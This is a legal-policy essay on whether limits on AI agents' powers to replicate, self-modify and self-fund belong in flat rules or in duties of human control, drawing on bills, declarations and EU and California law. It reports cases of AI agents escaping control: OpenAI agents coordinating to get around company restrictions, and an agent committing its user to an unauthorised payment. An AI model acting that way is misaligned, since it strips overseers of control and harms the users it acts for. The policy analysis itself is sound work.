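# Rules versus standards in drafting legal limits on AI agent powers

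## Rules, standards and the powers of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, a payment account or a computer's command line, with limited human direction. Legislators who want to limit what agents may do have two basic options. They can write what lawyers call a rule, which forbids particular powers, such as an agent's power to copy itself. Or they can write a standard, which places a general duty on the companies that build and run agents to keep them under human control, and leaves a court or regulator to decide later whether a company did enough. Versions of both appear in the bills and declarations of 2025 and 2026. Lawyers worked out most of the logic of this choice on subjects unrelated to software, above all traffic.

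*Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) illustrates the difference between rules and standards with speed limits. A limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule, because whether a driver has broken it depends only on the driver's speed. A law requiring people to drive "no faster than is reasonable" is a standard. To apply it, a court has to find out about the rain, the traffic and the state of the road, and then judge whether the speed was reasonable.

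In the 1990s Montana had no fixed speed limit and relied on a standard, requiring only that driving be "reasonable and prudent". As the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer recounts in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), drivers, police officers and judges had widely different ideas of what was prudent. Enforcement varied, drivers could not tell how fast they could legally drive, and in 1998 the Montana Supreme Court struck the law down as too vague.

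### What makes a command a rule

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, defines the difference by time. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act; a court gives a standard its content afterwards. On this view "drive reasonably" is not an empty command, and it need not be a crude one. A court may eventually hold that 50 was too fast for that bend in that fog, which is a finer judgment than any number on a sign. The driver just learns of it too late. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, accordingly treats the amount of detail in a law and the moment at which the detail arrives as separate features. A legislature can write one speed limit or forty, for different vehicles and weathers, and either way it has written rules. (Kaplow's main use for the definition is a comparison of costs, since rules usually cost more to write and standards more to apply.)

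A rule is a legal command whose content is largely fixed before anyone acts, and a standard is one whose content a court or regulator largely settles when applying it to a case. Korobkin describes a spectrum between the two, and laws can move along it. Suppose a statute requires landlords to provide "habitable" apartments, and a court holds that an apartment without heat fails the test. If later courts treat that decision as settling the matter for every unheated apartment, the standard now contains a rule. A rule can also become more like a standard, as when judges keep excusing drivers for going over 65 on grounds nobody could have predicted.

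Kaplow's definition does not address how easily an official can apply the law once its content is known. Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, calls this "formal realizability", a term borrowed from the nineteenth-century German jurist Rudolf von Jhering. At one extreme, an official checks for a short list of easily recognised facts and responds in a fixed way. At the other, the law refers directly to one of its own purposes, such as good faith or due care, and the official must assess the facts in light of it.

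Kennedy argues that this quality is logically independent of how general a law is. A drafter therefore cannot make a law clear just by making it narrow. An age of majority of 21 for all purposes is more general than an age of 21 for making contracts, but a birth certificate settles both. A duty of reasonable care with firearms is narrower than a duty of reasonable care with "any dangerous instrumentality", but it is no more mechanical.

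In practice the two qualities affect each other. Kennedy observes that a wide rule usually fits its purpose worse than a narrow one, but that narrow rules cause disputes about which one applies. If a state sets different ages for voting, drinking, driving and contracting, there are more borderline cases. A law with separate bans on several AI powers would have the same problem. An agent that rents a server and launches an altered version of itself there has arguably copied itself, changed itself and paid for its own computing, and the bans on these three acts may have different exceptions.

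Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, offers a further account, based on what officials do when a rule gives the wrong answer. Every rule of this kind, he observes, rests on a generalisation. A minimum driving age of sixteen rests on the belief that people below it tend not to drive responsibly. The belief is false of some fifteen-year-olds, and plenty of adults drive badly. An official could treat the age as a rule of thumb and ignore it whenever it gives the wrong result, but for Schauer a rule exists only to the extent that officials decline to do this. The generalisation is then "entrenched", meaning that it is a reason for a decision even when following it does nothing for the rule's purpose. An experienced driver doing 70 in a 55 zone, in a sound car on a dry and empty road, therefore gets a ticket despite driving safely.

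Officials have some choice about whether to entrench a rule, and American courts have gone both ways. *Thinking Like a Lawyer* contrasts two Supreme Court decisions. In *United States v. Locke*, a statute required holders of certain land claims to file "prior to December 31". Locke filed on December 31 and lost the claim, although almost everyone agreed that Congress had meant to include that day. In *United States v. Kirby*, a Kentucky officer boarded a steamboat to arrest a mail carrier for murder, and a court convicted the officer of interfering with the mail. The Supreme Court held that the statute should not apply to such an arrest, whatever its words. Courts could treat a flat ban on self-copying agents either way, because its drafters choose the words but have much less control over how strictly judges will follow them.

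### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

The standard example for the fit between a rule and its purpose comes from *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, in which the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or airplanes. Hart concluded that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, where somebody has to take responsibility for deciding. New inventions keep adding cases to the penumbra.

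Lon Fuller, an American contemporary, attacked the supposedly settled core. Schauer (2008) retells Fuller's counterexample in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*: a group of patriots wants to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, yet it is far from obvious that it should be kept out. Fuller took this to show that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without asking what the rule is for.

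The park example also illustrates two ways a law can fit its purpose badly, though this reading is Schauer's, not Hart's. A law is over-inclusive when it catches conduct that does not cause the harm it aims to prevent, and under-inclusive when it misses conduct that does. If the ban is meant to keep the park quiet, it is over-inclusive because it catches a quiet electric car, and under-inclusive because it misses loud portable radios and political rallies.

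A law can have either fault even when its wording is perfectly clear. Nobody doubts that an electric car is a vehicle or that a radio is not one. Pointing out that everyone understands the words therefore doesn't answer a complaint that the law fits its purpose badly.

Courts may also find it easier to excuse conduct that a rule wrongly covers than to extend the rule to conduct it wrongly omits. In Schauer's example of a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" rule, admitting a well-behaved guide dog seems a small step, while stretching the rule to keep out bears and pigs looks more like an assertion of new authority. Schauer warns that this intuition depends on how one weighs wrongful uses of official power against wrongful failures to use it. Still, if judges share it, they will forgive a harmless breach of a ban on named AI powers more readily than they will extend the ban to a power its drafters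 forgot.

### Four contrasts that come apart

In everyday argument "rule" tends to mean a law that is precise, that its authors settled in advance, that governs conduct, and that works from a list. "Standard" then means a vague law whose content comes later, that concerns results, and that covers anything of the relevant kind. These are four different contrasts:

- A law can be precise or vague.
- Lawmakers can settle its content before people act, or a court can settle it afterwards.
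- It can govern what people do or the outcome they bring about.
- It can cover a closed list of things or an open class.

A list can still be vague. For example, the City of Boston's *Parks rules and regulations* forbid any vehicle "except a wheelchair, baby carriage or other like vehicle", and separately forbid using "a bicycle, scooter, roller skates, skateboard or the like". The drafters answered two of Hart's questions by naming bicycles and roller skates, but because they added "or the like", someone still has to decide what else is similar enough to be forbidden.

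A law can be a standard even if it contains a closed list of factors. Korobkin gives the example of *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California*, where the court had to decide when a contract may excuse a business from liability for its own negligence. The court named six facts that count against such a clause but did not fix their weights, so most parties still could not work out in advance whether a clause would be enforced.

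A law can define an outcome very precisely. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003) reports on a workshop about laws that fix a result and leave the method to the regulated firm. It compares two requirements for vegetation beside railway track. One requires the railway to control vegetation so that it "does not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility". The other requires that it "remains at least three feet away". Both let the railway mow, spray or use goats, but an inspector can enforce the second by measuring a distance.

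In a later presentation on regulatory design, Coglianese distinguishes laws that target one contributor to a problem from laws that target the whole problem. A command to install a warning sign in certain colours specifies an action aimed at one contributor. A "general duty" specifies an end, which is to address the ultimate problem. The three feet of clearance in the railway example falls between the two, since it specifies an end, but a small and measurable one. Debates about AI agents tend to contrast specific commands with general duties, which makes it easy to overlook rules that set small, measurable ends.

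### Three powers of AI agents

The three powers that matter most here are replication, self-modification and self-funding. An agent replicates when it starts another running copy of itself, on the same computer or a different one. It modifies itself when it changes the weights, code or instructions that determine how it behaves. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that fix how an AI model responds. An agent funds itself when it pays for its own operation with money it earns or controls, for instance by selling a service online and spending the proceeds on computer time.

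An agent with only one of these powers still depends on people. Somebody must pay for its computers, restart it when a machine fails, and repair it when the services it relies on change. Self-funding lets an agent pay its own bills. Replication lets it have a copy running elsewhere before anyone shuts down the original. Self-modification lets it repair its own code or remove a limit that its developer built in. An agent that lacks any one of the three is fragile. Copies without money stop when the hosting account is empty, and an agent that has money but runs in only one place ends when somebody shuts it down. An agent with all three could in principle keep running without anyone's support, which was the aim of a project called Automaton.

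Legislators worry about uncontrolled autonomy, meaning an agent operating in a way that the people responsible for it cannot direct, correct or stop. The powers are distinct from this danger, since an agent might hold all three and still halt whenever its operator tells it to. A ban on the powers therefore rests on a generalisation in Schauer's sense and, like any other, can be over-inclusive or under-inclusive.

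A drafter also has to choose whether the law binds the developer who builds the agent, the deployer who uses it or, in theory, the agent itself. This choice matters particularly for standards. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that courts judge whether a person took reasonable care by asking how other people would have performed, and that judges cannot do this for an AI's own decisions. Where human and machine performance are both measurable, as in reading medical scans, regulators could instead set a minimum score, probably starting at the human level. It is hard to see what score could measure whether an agent stays under control. Placing the duty on the company avoids much of this problem, because a court can compare one developer's precautions with another's.

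Drafters also have to decide whether to forbid having a power or using it. Many American states ban the possession of burglar's tools. *Thinking Like a Lawyer* remarks that the real concern is burglary, and that the ban on tools is a more specific means of preventing it. A law on AI agents could likewise forbid deploying an agent that can copy itself, or it could penalise only the copying. The first approach lets officials step in before any copy exists, but it also covers agents that would never have made one.

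### Two model clauses

The two clauses below are illustrations, not quotations from any bill. Each is a simple specimen of its type.

> **Clause A (a ban on named powers).** No person may deploy an AI agent that can, without human approval each time, start a copy of itself, change its own weights or code, or pay for its own operation from funds it controls.

> **Clause B (an outcome duty).** Any person who develops or deploys an AI agent must take reasonable care to prevent it from operating outside effective human control.

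Clause A binds deployers and limits which powers an agent may have. Its list is closed, and most of its content is fixed when it passes. But it is less exact than it looks, because whether an agent "can" start a copy of itself depends on its surroundings as well as its abilities. A model with the password to a cloud computing account may be able to, while the same model on a sealed machine cannot. The clause also covers only changes to weights and code, so an agent that rewrites only the stored instructions it works from does not breach it, even though the agent has modified itself under the definition above.

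Clause B binds developers as well as deployers and covers any way an agent might escape control, including ways nobody has thought of yet. It leaves courts to decide what "reasonable care" and "effective human control" mean. It aims at an outcome but does not guarantee it. A developer who took every sensible precaution and still lost control of an agent would not be in breach, whereas a stricter law could make the loss of control itself an offence.

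Both clauses deal with what *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls an agent's "automation boundary", the line between actions that need human involvement and actions the agent carries out alone. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to consider a system's level of autonomy in their risk management, which for an agent means considering where that line runs. Clause A draws part of the line by statute, since the three acts it names always need a person's approval. Under Clause B, the company draws the line and may later have to defend its choice in court.

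Small changes of wording would make Clause A more like a standard and Clause B more like a rule. Adding "or any similar power" to Clause A would open its list, as Boston did with its own. Clause B could instead require that an operator be able to halt every running copy of an agent within sixty seconds. That would still regulate outcomes and leave the method to the developer, but an inspector could test it with a stopwatch. It would also cover much less than the original, because an agent can do a lot of damage before anyone thinks to stop it.

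## The case for banning named powers

Supporters of laws like Clause A believe that a few powers deserve a flat ban because they could put an AI system beyond correction. They make their case mainly in four proposals. The oldest is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Chinese and Western scientists issued after a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, followed a conference in New Orleans. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress. Five days later Representative Ro Khanna announced plans for a Human Control Over AI Act.

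### Powers that put a system beyond correction

Companies often find and fix a product's faults after releasing it, but this only works if somebody can still turn the product off or change it. An agent that has copied itself can survive being turned off, and an agent that rewrites itself can undo a repair. Supporters of a ban therefore treat these powers differently from skills such as playing chess or writing code.

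The American bills focus on recursive self-improvement, or RSI, in which AI designs and builds better AI. A model can contribute without changing its own weights, by doing the research that produces its successor. The IDAIS statement also covers this, since its line on self-copying extends to creating new systems "of similar or greater abilities". The worry is that people will run out of time to make corrections. In The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now leads an AI safety research firm, says that using AI to train new AI speeds up both the technology and its dangers. Critics add that companies deploy each new system before they understand its risks.

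Some of this is already happening. The evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

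The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, also cites an incident that came to light in July 2026. More than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own, sent each other tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The incident is good evidence that a company can lose control of its agents without knowing it, but weaker evidence for banning these particular powers, because the senator's account does not describe agents copying or altering themselves.

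### Acting before the damage is done

Under a standard like Clause B, a court often rules only after something has gone wrong. That is tolerable when the court can repair the harm, for instance by ordering compensation. But if an agent has spread to machines that nobody can find, the developer will be unable to obey a judge's order to delete the copies. In the worst case that supporters have in mind, there may be no courts left. The IDAIS statement compares the danger to thermonuclear war and calls for tests of each red line before there is a meaningful risk that a system will cross it. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) quotes Sanders as saying that a driver racing towards a cliff should brake, not merely "ease up on the gas pedal".

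If this is right, banning too much is a fairly minor mistake. It delays some useful products, but the legislature can amend the law the next year, whereas a legislature that bans too little may not get another chance. The strength of this argument depends on how likely the worst case is. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the bill in a personal capacity, calls an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. At those odds, almost any delay is worth accepting. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million will care more about what a ban would delay, including the "medical breakthroughs" that Casar himself hopes for, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

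The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to act early, but a law can allow early action without listing any powers. One example is California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced in December 2026. It would let the state's emergency services office intervene after a finding that AI is advancing at a pace that could threaten security or developers' ability to control their systems. The office could then limit research on the most advanced models, restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, or delay a new model's internal deployment. This trigger is a standard, and officials could apply it before anyone was hurt. Preferring a list also requires believing that officials and companies will not make such judgments reliably or in time.

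### Holding out against commercial pressure

The sponsors say that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have not taken meaningful steps to back up their own safety promises. According to Sanders's office, Meta said it would "stop development", and OpenAI said it would "halt further development", if their technology outran their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023, to pause or delay its models if the models outpaced its safeguards.

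In each promise, the company itself decides whether the condition has been met, while its rivals are releasing products. A ban on a named power leaves the company much less room for interpretation and also binds its rivals, so a company that complies doesn't fall behind them. Casar told reporters that relying on voluntary commitments, based on each company's own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry".

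A short list may also be easier to agree on. The IDAIS statement presents its red lines as "an international coordination mechanism". Two governments with very different views of AI can both accept that no system should copy itself unsupervised, and each knows roughly what the other has promised. Within the United States, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has attracted people who agree on little else. Its online version shows 908 individual signatories and 313 organisations. The individuals include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI.

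These people have agreed only with the "spirit" of the Declaration's principles, though, and a bill is harder to agree on. The Alliance for Secure AI endorsed the Declaration, but when the Sanders-Casar bill appeared, the Alliance's chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised its sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

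In November 2026 Casar told a podcast that a narrower "skinny bill" against RSI alone might win some Republican votes. In California, State Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed a similar measure, a temporary pause on developing RSI. It is part of a package that would also require emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI, according to KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). An even milder federal proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have a federal testing centre track AI self-improvement and let federal evaluators ask developers for data about it, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

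A national ban also does not restrict foreign competitors. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. His bill and Khanna's both call on the government to seek such agreements, but President Trump told the United Nations in the week the bill was introduced that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. For now, an American ban would mainly protect American companies from competition with each other.

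### Who has to show that a system is safe

The IDAIS statement also puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the red lines, through rigorous tests, numerical guarantees or mathematical proofs. Naming the powers makes this more practical. Engineers can try to show that an agent cannot start a copy of itself on a given set of machines, but it is much less clear how they would prove that an agent is "under control".

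But a ban alone leaves the burden of proof on the prosecutor, who would have to show that a company charged under Clause A had an agent with one of the three powers. The burden shifts to developers when the law makes them get permission first, as both congressional proposals would. The Sanders-Casar bill would require companies to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026) describes Khanna's proposal from CNBC's account of a summary. The proposal would create an agency to license both training and deployment, and independent auditors inside every leading AI company would report directly to that agency.

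A licensing agency could equally ask a company to show that it had met an open-ended duty of control. So this argument supports licensing more than it supports a list, although a list would make the agency's questions more definite.

### How the four proposals are worded

The proposals differ on whether they ban a system from having a power or only from using it, and on whether they allow exceptions when someone gives permission.

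| Proposal | Having or using the power | Does approval lift the ban? | Whom it binds | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing red lines | Having it, for copying and self-improvement | Yes, if a human both approves and assists | Nobody directly; it asks governments to regulate developers | None named, though it would tie access to global markets to national compliance |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | Having it by design | No exception for copying; only "autonomous" self-improvement is forbidden | Nobody directly; it is a statement of principles | None for this clause |
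| Human Control Over AI Act | Mainly using it | Yes, if federal safeguards exist and an agency approves | The leading AI companies and their employees | Criminal penalties for disabling safeguards or knowingly deploying an unauthorised system |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Having it | Not for superintelligence; a federal charter would allow other advanced AI | Anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys a forbidden system | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" for companies |

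The Beijing red lines rule out any AI system with the ability to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The words "and assistance" make this stricter than Clause A, which requires only approval. A person who clicks "yes" on an agent's request has approved the copying but has hardly assisted with it. The statement's line on power-seeking forbids actions rather than abilities, specifically actions that "unduly increase" a system's power and influence.

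The Declaration's "No Reckless Architectures" clause opposes AI systems "designed so that they can" copy themselves, autonomously improve themselves, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. The word "designed" leaves a gap, because models sometimes acquire abilities in training that nobody planned. A developer could say that its model's ability to resist shutdown was unplanned.

Khanna's ban would cover models that recursively improve themselves or that, on their own, change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. It describes what a model does, so an unused ability to do these things might not count. The criminal penalties apply to people. For example, an employee would commit an offence by disabling a kill switch, a log or a containment system, or by knowingly deploying a system without authorisation. Courts have long experience with such charges, and a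 prosecutor would not need to show what the model could have done.

The Sanders-Casar bill is the broadest, and it has three layers:

- It permanently bans superintelligence, meaning a system that outperforms people in most domains or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
- It pauses work on systems whose training took 10^25 or more computing operations. The pause ends when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and has set clear rules, and companies then need a charter from the department.
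- It bans any system that displays a "superintelligence precursor characteristic".

The bill defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, bypassing restrictions to hack into computers, deceiving humans, and self-modification. A system needs only one of the six to fall under the bill. Stan writes that the sponsors' summary treats self-modification as a warning sign, but Reason and Roll Call both describe a ban.

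Reason objects that the bill would outlaw AI that is already in use. The bill's sponsors have said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which is very close to the first trait on their list. The objection may embarrass the sponsors less than Reason expects, because Casar says current models are already too powerful to control properly and wants Congress to ban such systems immediately. But it makes it hard to present the bill as a precaution against future systems alone.

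*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, compares the maximum prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. It does not explain the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An executive could therefore face prison for going ahead despite knowing of a serious risk that a model had a forbidden trait.

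### What the Declaration's poll asked

The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 76% of respondents agreed with a statement based on the "No Reckless Architectures" clause. The survey questioned 1,004 likely US voters online on February 19 and 20, 2026. The pollsters weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age, 2024 presidential vote and performance on attention checks, which included questions about politicians who do not exist. After weighting, the margin of error was 4.7 percentage points, about the same as for a simple random sample of 435 people.

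The statement, in the institute's wording, opposed building AI systems that would "self-replicate, autonomously self-improve, resist shutdown, or control weapons of mass destruction". Respondents could only accept or reject these four prohibitions together. A voter who was horrified by AI-controlled nuclear weapons but had no view on self-replication would probably have agreed. A legislator therefore cannot infer from the 76% how many people want to ban self-replication, or whether any of the four prohibitions would have majority support on its own. The statement also did not mention drawbacks, such as slower medical research, that might have changed some answers.

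The question format probably also raised agreement with the statement on forbidden powers. Respondents rated how much they agreed with it, and survey researchers have long known that people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer offers. Respondents instead had to choose between two opposing positions on the headline questions.

The same poll included principles that look more like Clause B. In total, 85% agreed that people should be able to understand, steer and restrict AI systems, and overrule them when necessary, and 83% agreed that operators must be able to shut powerful systems down promptly. These figures are somewhat higher than the 76% for the list of forbidden powers. The poll is decent evidence that American voters want people to stay in charge of AI, but not that they prefer a ban to a duty.

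### The missing ban on self-funding

Self-improvement or self-modification appears in all four proposals. The Beijing red lines and the Declaration also name self-copying. As of early December 2026, no American bill appears to have barred self-funding by name. The Beijing line against power-seeking might cover an agent that accumulated a fortune, but there is a good argument that an agent earning just enough to pay its server bill would not be "unduly" increasing its power.

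State legislators have come closest to banning named powers, in bills that deny AI systems legal personhood. One subsection of the Missouri House's *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act*, a committee version of two bills, would stop the law from recognising AI systems as entities capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to any form of property". It specifically mentions financial accounts and digital assets. Anything an AI system earns or manages would count as the property of the people or organisations responsible for it.

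This is a rule about who owns the money, and it would leave most self-funding alone. Suppose a company gives an agent the password to a payment account, and the agent sells translations online and spends the proceeds on computer time. Under the Missouri text the money belongs to the company throughout, and nothing in the subsection forbids the arrangement or attaches a penalty to it. Cryptocurrency is a harder case. Whoever holds the secret key to a digital wallet can spend what is in it, and an agent with the key can keep paying its bills whatever the law says about title. The bill would still be useful in one respect, because it would give officials a person or company to pursue for what the agent did with the money. (Another part of the bill imposes a general duty of oversight, which is closer to Clause B.)

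Supporters of the existing lists could reply that the lists do not need a separate ban on self-funding, because money alone does not stop an operator from shutting an agent down. That is true as long as the operator knows which machine the agent is running on and the other bans hold.

### Is the list arbitrary?

The absence of self-funding suggests a broader objection. The Beijing statement has five red lines, the Declaration's clause has four items and the Sanders-Casar bill has six, and the lists only partly overlap. A critic might conclude that each list mostly reflects who helped write it.

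Supporters reply, in part, that every rule draws its line somewhat arbitrarily. Nobody can prove that a speed limit should be 65 and not 64, but drivers are still better off with a number. This is a good answer to complaints about exactly where a line falls, but it is less helpful here because the critic is asking why these powers are on the list and others are not.

A better reply is that the core of each list follows from one idea, that the law should first protect people's ability to correct a system. If they keep that ability, they can deal with the system's other faults as they find them. Copying, self-modification and resistance to shutdown all threaten it directly. The Beijing line against deception also fits this idea, because it covers systems that could consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they are likely or able to cross the other lines. Without it,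 a developer's demonstration of compliance would be weak evidence.

Helping to design weapons doesn't fit this idea, because a perfectly obedient system could do it. Legislators would have to defend a ban on it on the separate ground that the harm is enormous. The reply therefore works well for a short list such as Clause A's and less well for the longer lists in the actual proposals.

Supporters can also say that nobody claimed the list was complete. The Beijing statement calls its red lines "non-exhaustive" and promises to add to them at later meetings. An incomplete list of real dangers can still be worth enforcing, though it remains a separate question whether the present lists match the danger. An open list is reasonable in a statement meant to begin international negotiations, but much harder to justify in a criminal law, because people who could face twenty years in prison need to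 know in advance which powers are on it.

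## The case for a duty to keep agents under human control

A list covers only the powers its drafters thought of, and an agent can cause trouble without using any of them. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) retells a story that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The agent did not copy or change itself, or pay for its own operation, so Clause A would not have stopped it.

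Clause B might have, because a court could ask whether a sensible company would have let the agent promise a five-figure sum without checking with its user. The company could answer that the agent was always under human control, because Heyneman could have switched it off. But the power to switch off an agent is of little use to someone who is asleep. Supporters of an outcome duty want courts to be able to hear this argument about any agent, regardless of what it did or how.

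### Aiming at the danger itself

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for companies that make the most advanced AI models, defines loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It then names self-replication, self-improvement, deception and power-seeking among the ways this could happen. A separate appendix lists fourteen capabilities for companies to consider, including self-replication, and describes the list as non-exhaustive.

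The powers that Clause A forbids are therefore warning signs under the Code. A company whose model can copy itself has to look into the risk, but it may be able to release the model if people can still reliably stop it. If a model might escape control in a way that no appendix mentions, the company has to address that risk too.

Supporters also argue that developers know far more than legislators about what their systems can do and which precautions work. A legislature that bans specific powers has to predict which ones will matter, while a duty leaves that prediction to developers, who test the systems and can change their design. Developers also have the most to gain from an optimistic prediction, so the argument for a duty holds only if the consequences of breaching it are serious enough to deter them.

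Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that laws that apply only to models with dangerous properties give developers an incentive not to investigate or disclose those properties. The Sanders-Casar bill's ban on precursor traits has this problem. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires the makers of the most capable models to test them adversarially, so a developer that doesn't test is in breach.

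Methods also change faster than statutes. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of the threshold of 10^26 training operations in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. That month OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by reasoning for longer before giving them. It also released o1-mini, a much smaller model that beat many leading systems at coding and mathematics and was almost certainly below the threshold.

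A legal limit that names a specific power, such as self-copying, can become outdated just as a numerical limit can. Developers now build systems in which several agents work on parts of a task in parallel. If one agent launches the others and they all run the same model, it is arguably copying itself whenever someone gives it a large task.

An open-ended duty can keep up with such changes without a new vote. The Code often requires companies to match the "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. The legal requirement therefore rises as the field improves. The drawback is that a company can fall out of compliance without changing anything it does.

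### Four duties under one name

Three official texts show how differently legislators can pursue the same outcome. *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, has applied since August 2025. *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53) became law in September 2025. The *AI Kill Switch Act* is a bill that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026.

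People call all of these outcome-based, but the label covers at least four kinds of law:

| Kind of law | What triggers a penalty or payment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm | The company's agent hurts someone | Strict product liability |
| Duty of reasonable care | The company's precautions were not good enough | Clause B |
| Duty to maintain a capability | The company cannot do a specified thing, such as shut a model down | AI Kill Switch Act |
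| Duty to write and follow a safety plan | The company has no plan, or departs from it | SB 53 |

Strict liability makes a company pay for harm its agent causes, even if the company was careful. This resembles a rule because the company knows in advance that it will pay, and the court does not have to decide which precautions were reasonable. Product liability is often less strict in practice, because many American courts call a design defective only if a reasonable alternative existed, which requires them to judge precautions. California's narrower AB 316 stops defendants from arguing in their defense that an AI system acted autonomously, but leaves the rest of the claim to ordinary law.

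A duty of reasonable care is the purest standard of the four because its content depends almost entirely on a later judgment. It can apply before anyone gets hurt if a regulator has power to enforce it. SB 1047 would have imposed such a duty for catastrophic harms. None of the three official texts explicitly imposes one, although Article 55 comes close.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires companies to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", report incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Systemic risks are those specific to the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affect the EU market, because of the models' reach or the harm they could do to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The article does not mention loss of control or specify how much mitigation is enough.

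The Code answers part of that question. A company that signs the Code must define tiers of risk for its models, based on measurable capabilities, with at least one tier that the current model has not reached. For most risks, the company may use another method if tiers are unsuitable, but not for loss of control, which is one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The company must also leave a safety margin, since tests can miss some of a model's capabilities. It may proceed only if it finds the risk "acceptable". Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risk again.

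The company decides where the tiers lie and what counts as acceptable, and must justify both. In effect, Article 55 is a standard that each company partly converts into its own rules. These rules don't fully protect the company; the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Companies that don't adhere to the Code must show "alternative adequate means" of complying, which the Commission assesses.

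The Code also directs readers to interpret every commitment in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. It therefore does not entrench even its precise parts, in Schauer's sense of the term. A company that met the letter of a measure while defeating its purpose would have a weak defence.

### SB 53 and the company's own plan

SB 53 mentions control of AI models but does not require anyone to maintain it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving one of three kinds of conduct. One of these is the model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The definition excludes an escape that could not plausibly lead to harm on that scale.

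The main duty is to write, publish and follow a plan. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The plan must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the risk that a model will get around oversight during internal use. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own plan.

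The regulated company writes this rule for itself before it acts, so if the plan is specific, the attorney general can compare it with what the company did. But the law sets no minimum for the thresholds, so a company with an undemanding plan could formally comply. The legislature found that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", yet no section of the law requires due care.

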